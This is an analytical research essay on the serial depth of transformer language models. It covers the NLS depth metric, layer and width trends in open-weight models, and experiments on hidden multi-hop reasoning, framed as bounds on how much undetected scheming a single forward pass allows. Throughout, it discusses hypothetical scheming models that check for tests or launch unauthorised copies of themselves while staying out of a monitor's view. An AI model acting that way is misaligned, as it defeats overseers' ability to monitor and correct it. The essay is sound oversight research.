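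For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the 1,954 from the detailed calculation. Doubling the width to 2,304 raises the rounded logarithm from 11 to 12, which adds four steps per layer, or 104 in total (about 5%). Doubling the number of layers to 52 doubles the total to 3,952. Yet the wider model has about four times as many parameters in its layers as the original, while the deeper model has only twice as many.

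The same formula gives about 800 steps for the smallest GPT-3 model and 8,100 for the largest. The largest model has 2,048 times as many parameters but only ten times as many serial steps, and most of that increase in steps comes from its extra layers.

If a schemer's check for opportunities takes a fixed number of operations and serial steps, each doubling of the model's width cuts the check's share of the compute to about a quarter, but reduces its share of the depth by only about 5%. Doubling the number of layers halves both shares.

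### Whether mixtures of experts are shallower

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model could be large without being deep, because its experts run in parallel. To test this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their program on an MoE design with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active. The program counted 4,096 serial steps, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model with a similar number of active parameters. They took this as evidence that MoE models are likely to be shallower than dense ones.

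But the MoE design had 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, which accounts for a factor of 1.7 out of the 2.75 between them. The remaining factor of 1.6 comes from the steps per layer, 146 for the MoE design and 235 for Gemma, and several differences unrelated to experts may contribute to it. The MoE design is narrower, and the program measured it at a context of 512 tokens, compared with 128,000 for Gemma. The context matters little, since by the hand calculation a 512-token context would remove only about 200 of Gemma 3 12B's 8,754 steps. Gemma's normalisations probably matter more. In the hand calculation they take 86 steps in every layer, and many transformers normalise about half as often.

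Routing can hardly shorten the serial path. In each layer, the router has to score the experts and choose among them, which adds a few steps before the token goes through an expert. If the chosen experts are narrower than a dense feed-forward block, their internal sums are shorter, but the model also has to add their outputs. An MoE model is shallower only if its developers give it fewer layers than they would have given a dense one.

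Google's next generation, Gemma 4, seems at first to show the opposite, because the version with half as many layers has the higher step count. Engels and colleagues ran the same program on both versions and got 21,235 steps for the MoE model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, and 13,750 for the dense 31B model. The MoE model has 30 layers, according to the Hugging Face page *Gemma 4 31B*, and the dense one has 60, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*.

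The extra steps come from sorting. To run the experts efficiently, the software sorts the tokens by expert, processes them in batches and puts them back in order. The program counts the sorting as serial steps, although it doesn't affect the output. Engels and colleagues leave it out when they derive by hand how depth grows. At the dense model's rate of about 229 steps per layer, 30 layers without the sorting would take about 6,900 steps, half the dense model's total. As in the earlier comparison, most of the remaining difference comes from the number of layers.

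### DeepSeek's loops and Kimi's memory

Among open-weight models, NLS depth correlates strongly with layer count, but Sheffield and colleagues found two clear exceptions, both Chinese models from 2026.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers. It carries four parallel residual streams instead of one, and mixes them around every block using a 4 × 4 table of numbers. To keep training stable, each row and each column of the table should add up to 1. The model divides every column by its sum, then every row by its sum. Dividing the rows moves the column sums slightly away from 1, so the model repeats the process. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), sets the number of rounds at 20. Each loop of 20 rounds adds 100 serial steps, and there are two loops per layer, so the loops add 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200 serial steps in total.

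These steps can't contain any scheming, because each loop takes in 16 numbers and has no learned parameters for training to adjust. Sheffield and colleagues call the high figure a flaw in their definition. They also found that removing the loops shortens the longest path by only 25%. This is probably because the mixing table depends on the streams as they were before the block. A circuit can therefore run the loop and the block in parallel, and the path through the block is nearly as long as the path through the loop.

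The figure also depends on how DeepSeek chose to do the arithmetic. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) replaces the loop with Newton's method, which typically needs far fewer rounds, though each round does more. Since NLS depth refers to the shallowest circuit with materially the same outputs, a method like this might lower the bound without changing the model. The definition could also be changed to allow gates that take 256-bit values. All 16 numbers would then fit on two wires, and a whole loop would count as one step. But the definition would need further changes to keep small learned parts of the network from also counting as a single step.

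Moonshot's Kimi-K3 is harder to dismiss. It uses Kimi Delta Attention, in which a layer keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at every token. Processing the text one token at a time makes a chain of updates as long as the text. But each update is linear, so a circuit can merge neighbouring updates without using the memory's contents, much as it can merge two moves of the shuffled cups. If, for illustration, each merge multiplies two 128 × 128 matrices, it takes about eight steps. A million tokens need 20 rounds of merging, which adds about 160 steps, more than the formula gives for an entire layer of an ordinary transformer.

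Unlike DeepSeek's loops, these steps work on a large memory that the model has learned to read and write, so some reasoning could happen there. Sheffield and colleagues consider Kimi-K3 somewhat concerning for this reason, though probably less so than a model that reached the same depth by stacking layers. They would like a measure that weights each path by how much computation happens along it, but nobody has developed one yet.

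Both distortions are small compared with the effect of latent reasoning, in which a model passes internal vectors from one step to the next without writing tokens, adding depth with every step.

### Available steps and used steps

The published figures depend on a model's design, not on what it has learned, so the program gives a network with random parameters the same number as a trained one of the same design. If training left half the layers doing nothing useful, a shallower circuit could replace the network, but the bound would stay the same until someone found that circuit.

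A bound like this can still rule out silent computations that need more steps than the model has. Like Korbak and colleagues, Sheffield and colleagues expect many dangerous actions, such as starting an unauthorised copy of a model inside the company, to need long chains of steps. They argue that a model can consider many strategies at once but must eventually develop and revise one of them.

The NLS formula counts steps that are far smaller than steps in an argument. Most are single rounds of addition inside a matrix multiplication. Carlsmith's imaginary network had about ten serial steps per layer, whereas the formula gives 76 for Gemma 3 1B and would give 93 for a model with a width of 16,000 and a context of a million tokens. Noticing that a situation looks like a test presumably takes at least one full attention or feed-forward block, which means dozens of gates. Carlsmith's ten steps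 of scheming therefore can't be meaningfully expressed as a share of Gemma 3 1B's 1,954 gates, because the resulting figure of about 0.5% would mix two different units. If each of the ten steps takes a layer, the share is 10 of the model's 26 layers. Layers are the better unit for estimating how many inferences fit into a forward pass, and NLS depth is more useful for comparing unusual designs with ordinary ones.

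Depth also doesn't measure how much a model computes in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues suggest separately tracking the total number of operations a system can perform without passing through natural-language-rooted tokens. They intend this measure mainly for groups of AI agents that exchange internal vectors, but it would also include the extra parallel computation that a wider model makes available to a schemer. It is proportional to a model's compute, so it has been growing much faster than depth.

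Models with the same depth can also do different amounts of silent reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues cite work that trained models to do several steps of a chain of thought within a single forward pass. This training doesn't change the NLS depth, because the model has the same layers and only uses them better.

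## How layer counts and width have changed since 2019

OpenAI released GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, in November 2019 with 48 layers. Kimi-K3, released in July 2026, has almost 1,900 times as many parameters but only 93 layers, slightly fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020. The table lists some of the largest models whose designs are public.

| Model | Released | Layers | Width | Total parameters | Active parameters | Width ÷ layers |
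|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Nov 2019 | 48 | 1,600 | 1.5B | 1.5B | 33 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 96 | 12,288 | 175B | 175B | 128 |
| PaLM 540B | Apr 2022 | 118 | 18,432 | 540B | 540B | 156 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 126 | 16,384 | 405B | 405B | 130 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 61 | 7,168 | 671B | 37B | 118 |
| Qwen3-235B | Apr 2025 | 94 | 4,096 | 235B | 22B | 44 |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 61 | 7,168 | 1T | 32B | 118 |
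| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 36 | 2,880 | 117B | 5.1B | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 61 | 7,168 | 1.6T | 49B | 118 |
| Kimi-K3 | Jul 2026 | 93 | 7,168 | 2.8T | 104B | 77 |
| Muse Spark Open | Oct 2026 | 62 | 8,192 | 816B | 42B | 132 |

The layer and parameter counts for GPT-2 XL and the MoE models (everything from DeepSeek-V3 on) come from a gallery of 111 architectures that Sebastian Raschka last updated in October 2026. Most of the widths come from the developers' reports and configuration files. Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi-K3, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and a width of 7,168. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), which analyses the model's released parameters, gives the same figures.

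Developers don't all count layers the same way. NVIDIA reports 108 layers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, but it counts each feed-forward block as a separate layer. For the models in the table, a layer includes one block that moves information between tokens and one feed-forward block. Counted that way, Nemotron 3 Ultra has between 50 and 60 layers.

### Dense models grew both ways, then mixtures added experts

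From GPT-2 XL to GPT-3, the number of layers doubled and the width grew 7.7 times. The next dense models kept growing in both depth and width, but slowly. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about a third more layers and width than GPT-3, and it is still the deepest model in the table.

Google's PaLM comes close with 118 layers, but each has a shorter serial path than a GPT-3 layer because its attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel. Cohere's Command A+, a 32-layer MoE model from May 2026, also runs these blocks in parallel. According to Sebastian Raschka, Cohere reports that this design gives about the same quality as sequential blocks and processes more tokens per second.

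DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model released at the end of 2024, departed from the pattern of dense models. It has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but less than half the depth and width. Redwood's NLS formula gives about 8,100 serial steps for GPT-3, 11,300 for Llama 3.1 405B and 5,200 for DeepSeek-V3. The formula is only approximate for MoE models, since it assumes a feed-forward block four times as wide as the residual stream and leaves out the routing. But the twofold difference between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 comes from the layer count and is too large for either simplification to explain.

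The extra parameters went into experts. Each feed-forward block in GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons, and every token uses all of them. In Kimi-K3, 92 of the 93 layers hold 896 experts with 3,072 neurons each, or about 2.75 million neurons per layer. The router sends each token to 16 of these experts, which together have 16 × 3,072 = 49,152 neurons, the same number as in a GPT-3 block. Each token also passes through two shared experts. Kimi-K3 therefore has far more neurons than GPT-3, but each token still goes through about as many layers, and uses about as many neurons in each, as it did six years earlier.

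Comparing each developer's models with its own earlier ones shows how little of the growth has gone into depth:

| Developer | Models | Total parameters | Active parameters | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 → V4-Pro | 671B → 1.6T | 37B → 49B | 61 → 61 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B → Qwen3.5 | 235B → 397B | 22B → 17B | 94 → 60 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 → GLM-5 | 355B → 744B | 32B → 40B | 92 → 78 |
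| MiniMax | M2 → M3 | 230B → 428B | 10B → 23B | 62 → 60 |
| Tencent | Hy3-preview → Hy4-preview | 295B → 770B | 21B → 49B | 80 → 78 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 → Kimi-K3 | 1T → 2.8T | 32B → 104B | 61 → 93 |

Total parameters grew by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 in every pair, but only Moonshot added layers. The other large open-weight models of autumn 2026 don't show a common direction. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL has 1.02 trillion parameters and 70 layers, StepFun's Step-5 Preview has 600 billion parameters and 92 layers, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters and 40 layers.

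Some of this stability comes from copying, since a developer planning an expensive training run has good reason to keep a shape that someone else has already trained successfully. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Mistral Large 3 and the Korean model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) all have 61 layers, and Raschka describes Mistral's model as a near-clone of DeepSeek's. These four models are therefore not four independent pieces of evidence that 61 is a good number. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models from November, says that three of the family's dense models take their depth and width from Qwen3 models as established baselines.

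The move to mixture-of-experts models also reduced how much silent computation a model can do per token. At two operations per active parameter, GPT-3 does about 350 billion operations per token and Llama 3.1 405B about 810 billion, while DeepSeek-V3 does 74 billion and Kimi-K3 does 208 billion. If a schemer's check for opportunities takes a fixed number of operations, it would use a larger share of the compute per token in Kimi-K3 than in GPT-3, and about the same share of the layers. It would also have less room in the residual stream, which holds 7,168 numbers in Kimi-K3 and 12,288 in GPT-3. If training put part of the check into a routed expert, that part would run only on tokens routed to that expert.

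The number of tokens a model can read at once has grown. GPT-3 could read 2,048 and Kimi-K3 can read about a million, so processing a full context takes about 300 times as many operations in Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 also has 16 times as many parameters, in which it can store conclusions that it would otherwise have to work out. Large open models can therefore do more parallel work across long texts and store more information, but they do not do more computation on each token.

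### Depth as the fourth root of size

Sheffield and colleagues plotted the NLS depth of open-weight models against their active parameters and found that depth grows roughly as the number of active parameters to the power 0.26. At that rate, a model with ten times the active parameters is 1.8 times as deep, and one with a thousand times as many is six times as deep.

If a dense model kept the same shape as it grew, its layer count would grow as the cube root of its parameter count, since parameters are proportional to layers × width². An exponent of 0.26 means that width has grown faster than depth. Some theory also favours this. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) cites 2020 work by Levine and colleagues, who found that extra layers help a great deal up to a threshold that depends on the width, and much less beyond it. Their fit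 puts the best shape for a dense model with a trillion parameters at a width of about 30,000 and about 95 layers, compared with GPT-3's 96 layers.

To turn the exponent into a forecast, Sheffield and colleagues combine it with two other assumptions:

- The compute used to train frontier models grows five times a year, as it has in the past according to the research group Epoch AI.
- Developers follow the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 result by Hoffmann and colleagues on how to get the most out of a training budget. These recommend increasing parameters and training data in equal proportion, so active parameters grow as the square root of compute, or about 2.24 times a year.

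Depth then grows as the eighth root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, depth grows by 22% a year and doubles in about three and a half years.

The 0.26 exponent is an average, and individual models vary widely around it. Qwen3-235B has 22 billion active parameters and 94 layers, while Command A+ has 25 billion and 32 layers. On the trend, tripling depth would require increasing active parameters more than sixtyfold, which would take over five years at the assumed rate. A single design decision can therefore change a model's depth as much as years of scaling. Because developers copy one another, the fit also contains less independent information than the number of points suggests.

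The square-root rule has been far off for open models. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, while *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion for a model with 32 billion active parameters. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so Kimi K2 used about nine times as much compute as GPT-3. Under the rule, it should have about three times as many active parameters as GPT-3, or 540 billion. Instead, it has over 80% fewer than GPT-3, and the extra compute went into training on more text. GPT-3 is an awkward baseline because it trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, far below the roughly 20 that the Chinchilla laws recommend. But Kimi K2 is far above that ratio, at about 480 tokens per active parameter.

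Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, explains why developers moved away from large models. The Chinchilla laws minimise the cost of training, but after ChatGPT the cost of running models became a large part of the total. A smaller model trained for longer than the Chinchilla optimum costs more to train but less to run. Developers also learned to transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one by training the small one on the large one's outputs. Fast, cheap token generation became more valuable once models began writing long chains of reasoning.

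Erdil didn't expect the shrinking to last, and Kimi-K3 is evidence for his view. It has 3.25 times the active parameters of Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier, so growth was faster than the rule's 2.24. With the exponent of 0.26, that growth implies about 83 layers, and Moonshot used 93. Depth would double in a little over two years if every developer's active parameters grew this fast, but scaling wouldn't increase depth if active parameters stayed flat.

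The estimate that training compute grows five times a year covers the whole frontier, where most of the leading models are closed. Compute grew only nine-fold over the five years from GPT-3 to Kimi K2, far below that rate. The forecast may therefore fit closed developers better than open ones, but nobody outside the closed companies can check it against their models' layer counts.

Depth in open models has so far grown more slowly than the forecast of a doubling every three to four years. Layer counts did grow at about the predicted rate from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1 405B, by 23% a year. But if depth had grown by 22% a year since GPT-3, the deepest models would now be more than three times as deep as GPT-3, with NLS depths around 27,000. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model that reasons in text with an NLS depth above 17,000, and no significant growth in depth over recent years.

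### What a layer costs

Layer 62 can't start processing a token until layer 61 has finished with it, and adding more chips doesn't remove that wait. A developer can put different layers on different chips to process many tokens at once, but each token still has to pass through every layer in order before the model can write the next word.

Width and experts are easier to spread across chips. Several chips can each multiply a vector by part of a large matrix and then combine the results. Experts in the same layer don't depend on each other, so they can sit on separate chips. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. With 64, each could hold 14 of a layer's 896 experts. But the chips have to exchange results in every layer, and part of the time each exchange takes is fixed, however narrow the layer is. A model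 with many narrow layers spends this fixed time more often and does less computation between exchanges.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists Kimi-K3's output speed as 32.9 tokens per second, or about 30 milliseconds per token and a third of a millisecond per layer. This is an average for a commercial service, not the fastest possible time, and it depends on the hardware and how many users share it. It still gives an idea of how depth affects a customer's wait. At this speed, an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about five minutes. One more layer would add about three seconds, and doubling the number of layers would add another five minutes.

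Developers seem to take this into account. Sebastian Raschka describes Mistral Small 3.1 as designed for low latency. It has 40 layers, compared with 62 in Gemma 3 27B, a model of similar size. Erdil points out that before reasoning models, a model was roughly fast enough if it kept up with a human reader. That standard is too low when a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees.

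Long written reasoning also competes with depth for time. Suppose a developer has time to run 100,000 layers in sequence on a hard question. A 100-layer model could write 1,000 tokens in that time, and a 200-layer model could write 500. The shallower model can stop after 50 tokens if a question turns out to be easy, while the deeper one must run all 200 layers for every token, however simple. Latency therefore gives developers a commercial reason to get their serial steps from written tokens, which a monitor can read. That reason could disappear if silent steps within a forward pass turned out to be much more useful than written ones.

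Adding layers also increases memory use, though newer designs have reduced this effect. A model caches intermediate results from its attention blocks so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. In an ordinary design, every layer adds to this cache at every token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has 61 layers, stores 68.6 kilobytes per token. Its Kimi-K3 has 93 layers but stores only 27 kilobytes per token, because 69 of those layers keep a memory of fixed size and only 24 keep a cache that grows with the text.

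*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more computation and memory deeper models need when the total size stays the same. It timed models of about 400 million parameters, ranging from 16 layers with a width of 1,216 to 70 layers with a width of 640, on a text of 4,096 tokens. The number of operations rose from about 3.0 trillion in the shallowest model to 4.4 trillion in the deepest. The computation for comparing tokens with one another and the size of the cache are both proportional to layers × width, which more than doubles between these two shapes.

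Running time rose faster than the operation count, since smaller matrix multiplications and more sequential steps leave the hardware partly idle. But these tests used A100 chips, which date from 2020, and tiny models that processed a text all at once. They don't measure how long an extra layer takes when a frontier model generates one token at a time.

### Attempts to make deep stacks worthwhile

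Extra layers add latency, and in the standard design the later ones often do little to improve the model. Each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the stream itself, so as the stream grows in magnitude, an output of a given size changes it less. The last layers may end up making small adjustments to a nearly finished vector, and neighbouring layers become hard to tell apart. Developers adopted this design to fix a worse problem in the original transformer, which normalised the stream after every addition and, in deep models, made the training signal unstable as it travelled back through the layers.

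Several newer designs change how information passes from layer to layer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's four parallel residual streams come from one of these, hyper-connections. In the original version, the model learns freely how to mix the streams, whereas DeepSeek restricts the mixing with its 20-round loops. The four streams together hold 28,672 numbers per token, so DeepSeek widened the channel between layers without widening the blocks.

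With attention residuals, each block receives a weighted mix of the separate outputs of earlier blocks instead of their sum, and the weights depend on the token. A late layer can thus pick out layer 5's output even after fifty other layers have added theirs. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, 2026) describes a test by the Kimi team on a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Attention residuals made the size of layer outputs more similar across depths, and the model did better on every task the team tried.

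Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so Kimi-K3 uses a version that needs less. It groups its layers into eight sections, adds up the outputs within each section as usual, and lets later layers select from at most nine vectors. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot says this makes training about 25% more efficient and adds less than 2% overhead. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from another developer, reports that the sectioned version reduced prediction error (the loss) by about 0.017 on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters and raised scores on a set of grade-school math problems by nearly five points.

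A redesign can improve a model without making extra layers more useful, though. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) tests another redesign, which gives the residual stream more capacity than the blocks use for computation. At a fixed width of 512, it reduced the loss by about 0.05 in both an 8-layer and a 64-layer model, so the benefit of adding layers stayed about the same.

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark to separate these two effects. They trained ten designs with the same parameter budget, ranging from shallow and wide to deep and narrow, and tuned the learning rate for each.

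| Design, about 400 million parameters | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 | At 16 layers |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | Still improving at 70 layers |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | Still improving at 70 layers |

As the models got deeper and narrower, the standard design got worse, while the designs with hyper-connections and full attention residuals got better. To see whether the later layers had become more useful, Wang and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in the 32-layer models and measured how much this changed what each later layer added. In the last three quarters of the standard model, about 1% of layer pairs showed a strong dependence, compared with 7% with hyper-connections and 16% with full attention residuals. Swapping two late layers caused serious damage in about 8% of cases in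 the standard model, 35% with hyper-connections and 46% with full attention residuals. Far more of the late layers in these two designs seem to build on specific earlier results, as steps in a chain of inferences would have to.

However, the frontier models don't use the designs that benefited most from depth. The restricted hyper-connections that DeepSeek uses did best at 24 layers. The sectioned attention residuals that Moonshot uses did best at 20 layers, with a loss of 2.715, which rose to 2.730 at 32 layers. Wang and colleagues found a likely cause in the first section. Until the model has saved its first section summary, its layers give almost no weight to the output of the layers just before them and keep rereading the original token instead. This wasted the first eight layers of the 32-layer model. For DeepSeek's version, they suspect that repeated mixing makes the four streams more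 and more alike, so that earlier contributions are harder to distinguish in later layers.

These are small models, and the unrestricted designs also have problems. One run with hyper-connections broke down at 500 million parameters, and the clear benefit from depth had disappeared at 1.6 billion. Full attention residuals kept their advantage at that size but needed the most memory. The benchmark undermines the assumption that Kimi-K3's attention residuals are what made 93 layers worthwhile. It is too early to conclude that the extra layers are wasted, because no comparable experiment exists at the scale at which Moonshot trained the model.

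If the full version worked at frontier scale, depth could grow much faster than the fourth-root trend. A dense model with 100 billion parameters and GPT-3's proportions would have about 80 layers and a width of about 10,000. With the proportions of the deepest models in the benchmark, it would have about 465 layers and a width of 4,200. That is nearly six times as many layers for the same number of parameters, an increase that would take almost nine years if depth grew 1.22 times a year. Each token would have to pass through all these layers in sequence, so a developer would need a large gain in quality to justify the extra depth.

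### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the layer counts of their leading models. All the table entries for 2024 onwards therefore come from developers that are usually some months behind the frontier, or from smaller open-weight models released by frontier companies, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma.

Outsiders can roughly estimate a closed model's size from its price and speed. Erdil did this in December 2024 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI served at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for GPT-4. He modeled the cost of running networks of different sizes on a given chip and estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, perhaps an eighth to a ninth of GPT-4's 1.8 trillion. He said this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. He put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic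 had apparently both made their models much smaller from one generation to the next.

It is hard to infer a model's depth from its size or speed. Two open models with similar active parameters can differ threefold in layers. GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens per second, or one every 7 to 10 milliseconds. If each layer took a third of a millisecond, the average for Kimi-K3, GPT-4o would have only 20 to 30 layers, which is implausibly few for a model of its quality, so the time per layer must vary a great deal between models and services. A company can also have a small model draft several tokens ahead and use the large one to check them all in a single pass, which makes the large model look faster than its depth would allow.

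OpenAI has said that the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but it has never published GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice the NLS depth of the deepest open-weight one, which puts their informal ceiling at about 34,000. A standard transformer as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, with a million-token context, would reach that ceiling at about 365 layers. Each layer adds latency, so a model that millions of people use interactively is unlikely to have that many. This argument is weaker for a model that a company runs only internally, on problems where it can wait longer for an answer.

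## Experiments on what extra layers add

The number of layers limits how many steps a forward pass can perform in sequence, but training determines what the layers do. A 90-layer model might perform 90 different steps, or it might perform ten and use the other layers to refine the result. To find out which, researchers have trained models of the same size with different depths and widths, and have skipped or altered individual layers in models that were already trained.

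### The same parameters in a deeper stack

Early results suggested that a model's shape hardly matters. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that loss depended mostly on the number of parameters and only weakly on depth and width. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a model with GPT-2 XL's 48-layer shape. Levine and colleagues published a theory the same year in which useful depth grows only with the logarithm of width, so adding a fixed number of useful layers requires multiplying the width by a constant factor.

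But loss is an average over ordinary text, where few tokens need a long chain of inferences, so two models with similar loss could differ more in reasoning. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares a 36-layer model with a 9-layer model about twice as wide, each with 1.01 billion parameters outside the embedding tables. The deeper model scored consistently higher on an average of six benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. But nine layers is very few for a model this size, and the experiment doesn't show how far the benefit of adding layers continues. According to *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026), Petty and colleagues found diminishing returns from depth in 2024, when they compared models of equal size on language modelling and on combining familiar elements in new ways.

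Wang and colleagues come closer to testing reasoning, because they scored their 400-million-parameter models on maths, science and coding problems as well as general text. With hyper-connections or full attention residuals, the maths and science scores improved steadily as the models became deeper and narrower, but the trends were weak or irregular with the standard design.

At a fixed total size, a deeper model is narrower and has smaller embedding tables, which leaves more parameters for its layers (345 million in the 70-layer model, compared with 284 million in the 16-layer one). To check whether this explained the gains from depth, the researchers ran a second series in which every model had about 300 million parameters in its layers. The two newer designs still improved with depth, even though the deeper models were now smaller overall.

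These scores measure the probability a model gives to each token of a known answer while reading it. A model can score higher by getting better at predicting written solutions, even if it can't work out any more of them without writing out the steps.

### How many layers one more step takes

Experiments that vary the number of steps are more informative about silent reasoning. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on facts about invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". They then asked the models questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", which takes two hops. The models had to answer immediately, and the test questions combined known facts in ways not seen in the training questions.

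In one experiment they varied the number of layers, using enough training data for a 12-layer model to succeed:

| Question | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

A model needed three layers to get above 90% on two hops, four layers on three hops and five on four hops, or about one more layer for each additional hop. Yao and colleagues kept the width the same, so the deeper models also had more parameters. But their findings from inside a trained model suggest that the order of the layers matters more than the extra size.

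Researchers studied a 12-layer model that could answer four-hop questions. They trained simple classifiers to identify the intermediate people from the model's internal vectors, and found all of them at the last token before the answer. They then replaced that token's vector, one layer at a time, with the vector from a question that differed in a single intermediate person. Changing the first person hurt the answer most in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people mattered in later layers still, so the model was looking up the people one after another through successive layers.

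The doubling method from Sanford and colleagues' lookup task would take fewer layers, but it doesn't work here because the intermediate people don't appear in the prompt. To merge two relations in advance, the model would need to have stored where each pair of relations leads for every person, and 20 relations make 400 pairs. A scheming model that reasons from memorized facts about its developer would probably face the same difficulty.

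Yao and colleagues also prove that depth must grow in proportion to the number of hops, provided that the model's attention pattern doesn't depend on the person the question starts from. Their bound is

layers ≥ hops / (8 × bits of precision × width × heads)

For the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768 and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.2 million with 16-bit numbers. The theorem requires only one layer per 1.2 million hops, so it can't explain why the trained models needed one layer per hop. The reason is probably the kind of solution that training finds.

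Longer chains also needed far more training examples. On the larger dataset, the 12-layer model learned two hops from 20,000 questions, three from 200,000 and four from two million. Most of the increase came from the growing number of possible combinations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. Models the size of GPT-2 Large, which have three times as many layers, did not need noticeably less data.

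Training the model on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, cut the number of four-hop questions it needed from two million to 100,000. The model built the circuits for the early hops first and added the later ones on top. Mixing questions of all lengths from the start helped only modestly.

Other small experiments also find about one step per layer. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a four-layer model with a width of 128 learned to chain three steps. The same model succeeded only 11.9% of the time when the task required it to combine steps in parallel, and exceeding one step per layer took a much greater width. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) predicts a similar trade-off for remembered facts. Without writing out intermediate answers, a model needs either a very wide feed-forward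 block or a vector length that grows exponentially with the number of hops, but a single layer of modest width is enough if it can write them.

In a toy experiment on small transformers with one to five layers, each extra hidden step took about three extra layers, a less encouraging rate for a schemer. The models had a visible task and a hidden one, both based on reading words such as "two" and "double". For the visible task, they kept a running count of the letters in the words, modulo 5 (the remainder after dividing by 5), and wrote down each total. For the hidden task, they treated the words as instructions for changing a second number, adding two for "two" and multiplying by two for "double", also modulo 5. They could write down only the final value of that number.

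The figure of three layers per step is rough, and it reflects the method these models learned rather than the minimum the task requires. The models were tiny, and a million training examples may not have been enough for them to learn an efficient method. A more efficient method is to merge the steps in pairs, as with the shuffled cups. This works because any series of these instructions is equivalent to one multiplication followed by one addition, and there are at most 25 such combinations modulo 5.

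If the two rates carried over to large models, Kimi-K3's 93 layers would allow a chain of about 90 remembered facts or about 30 hidden steps. But the models in both experiments were trained on almost nothing except the task, whereas a large model also uses its layers for everything else it has learned.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces shorter chains in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated internal features for Texas, then used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. The model also picked possible rhyming words before writing a line of verse, then wrote the line to end with one of them. So models trained on ordinary text do chain facts without writing out the steps, and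 they plan a little way ahead. These examples involve only a few steps, though, and are not evidence that such models can do dozens.

### What the upper half of a model does

Large models have many more layers than these short chains need. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied what the extra layers do, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They mostly used grade-school maths problems, because earlier work had found that interfering with layers reduces performance on maths most.

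The first experiment measured how much each layer changes the residual stream relative to the stream's size. This relative change stays fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle, and rises slightly in the last few layers. Much of the first half removes information from the stream, while the second half mainly strengthens what is already there.

A small change could still be important, so they also skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on later layers, a test that Wang and colleagues later adopted. They recorded the largest change across all tokens and prompts to avoid missing a layer that matters only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers a great deal, much more than skipping one in the second half.

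The upper layers were still useful, since removing one affected next-token prediction about as much as removing a lower one. But each upper layer seemed to contribute without relying much on the others, as if they ran in parallel.

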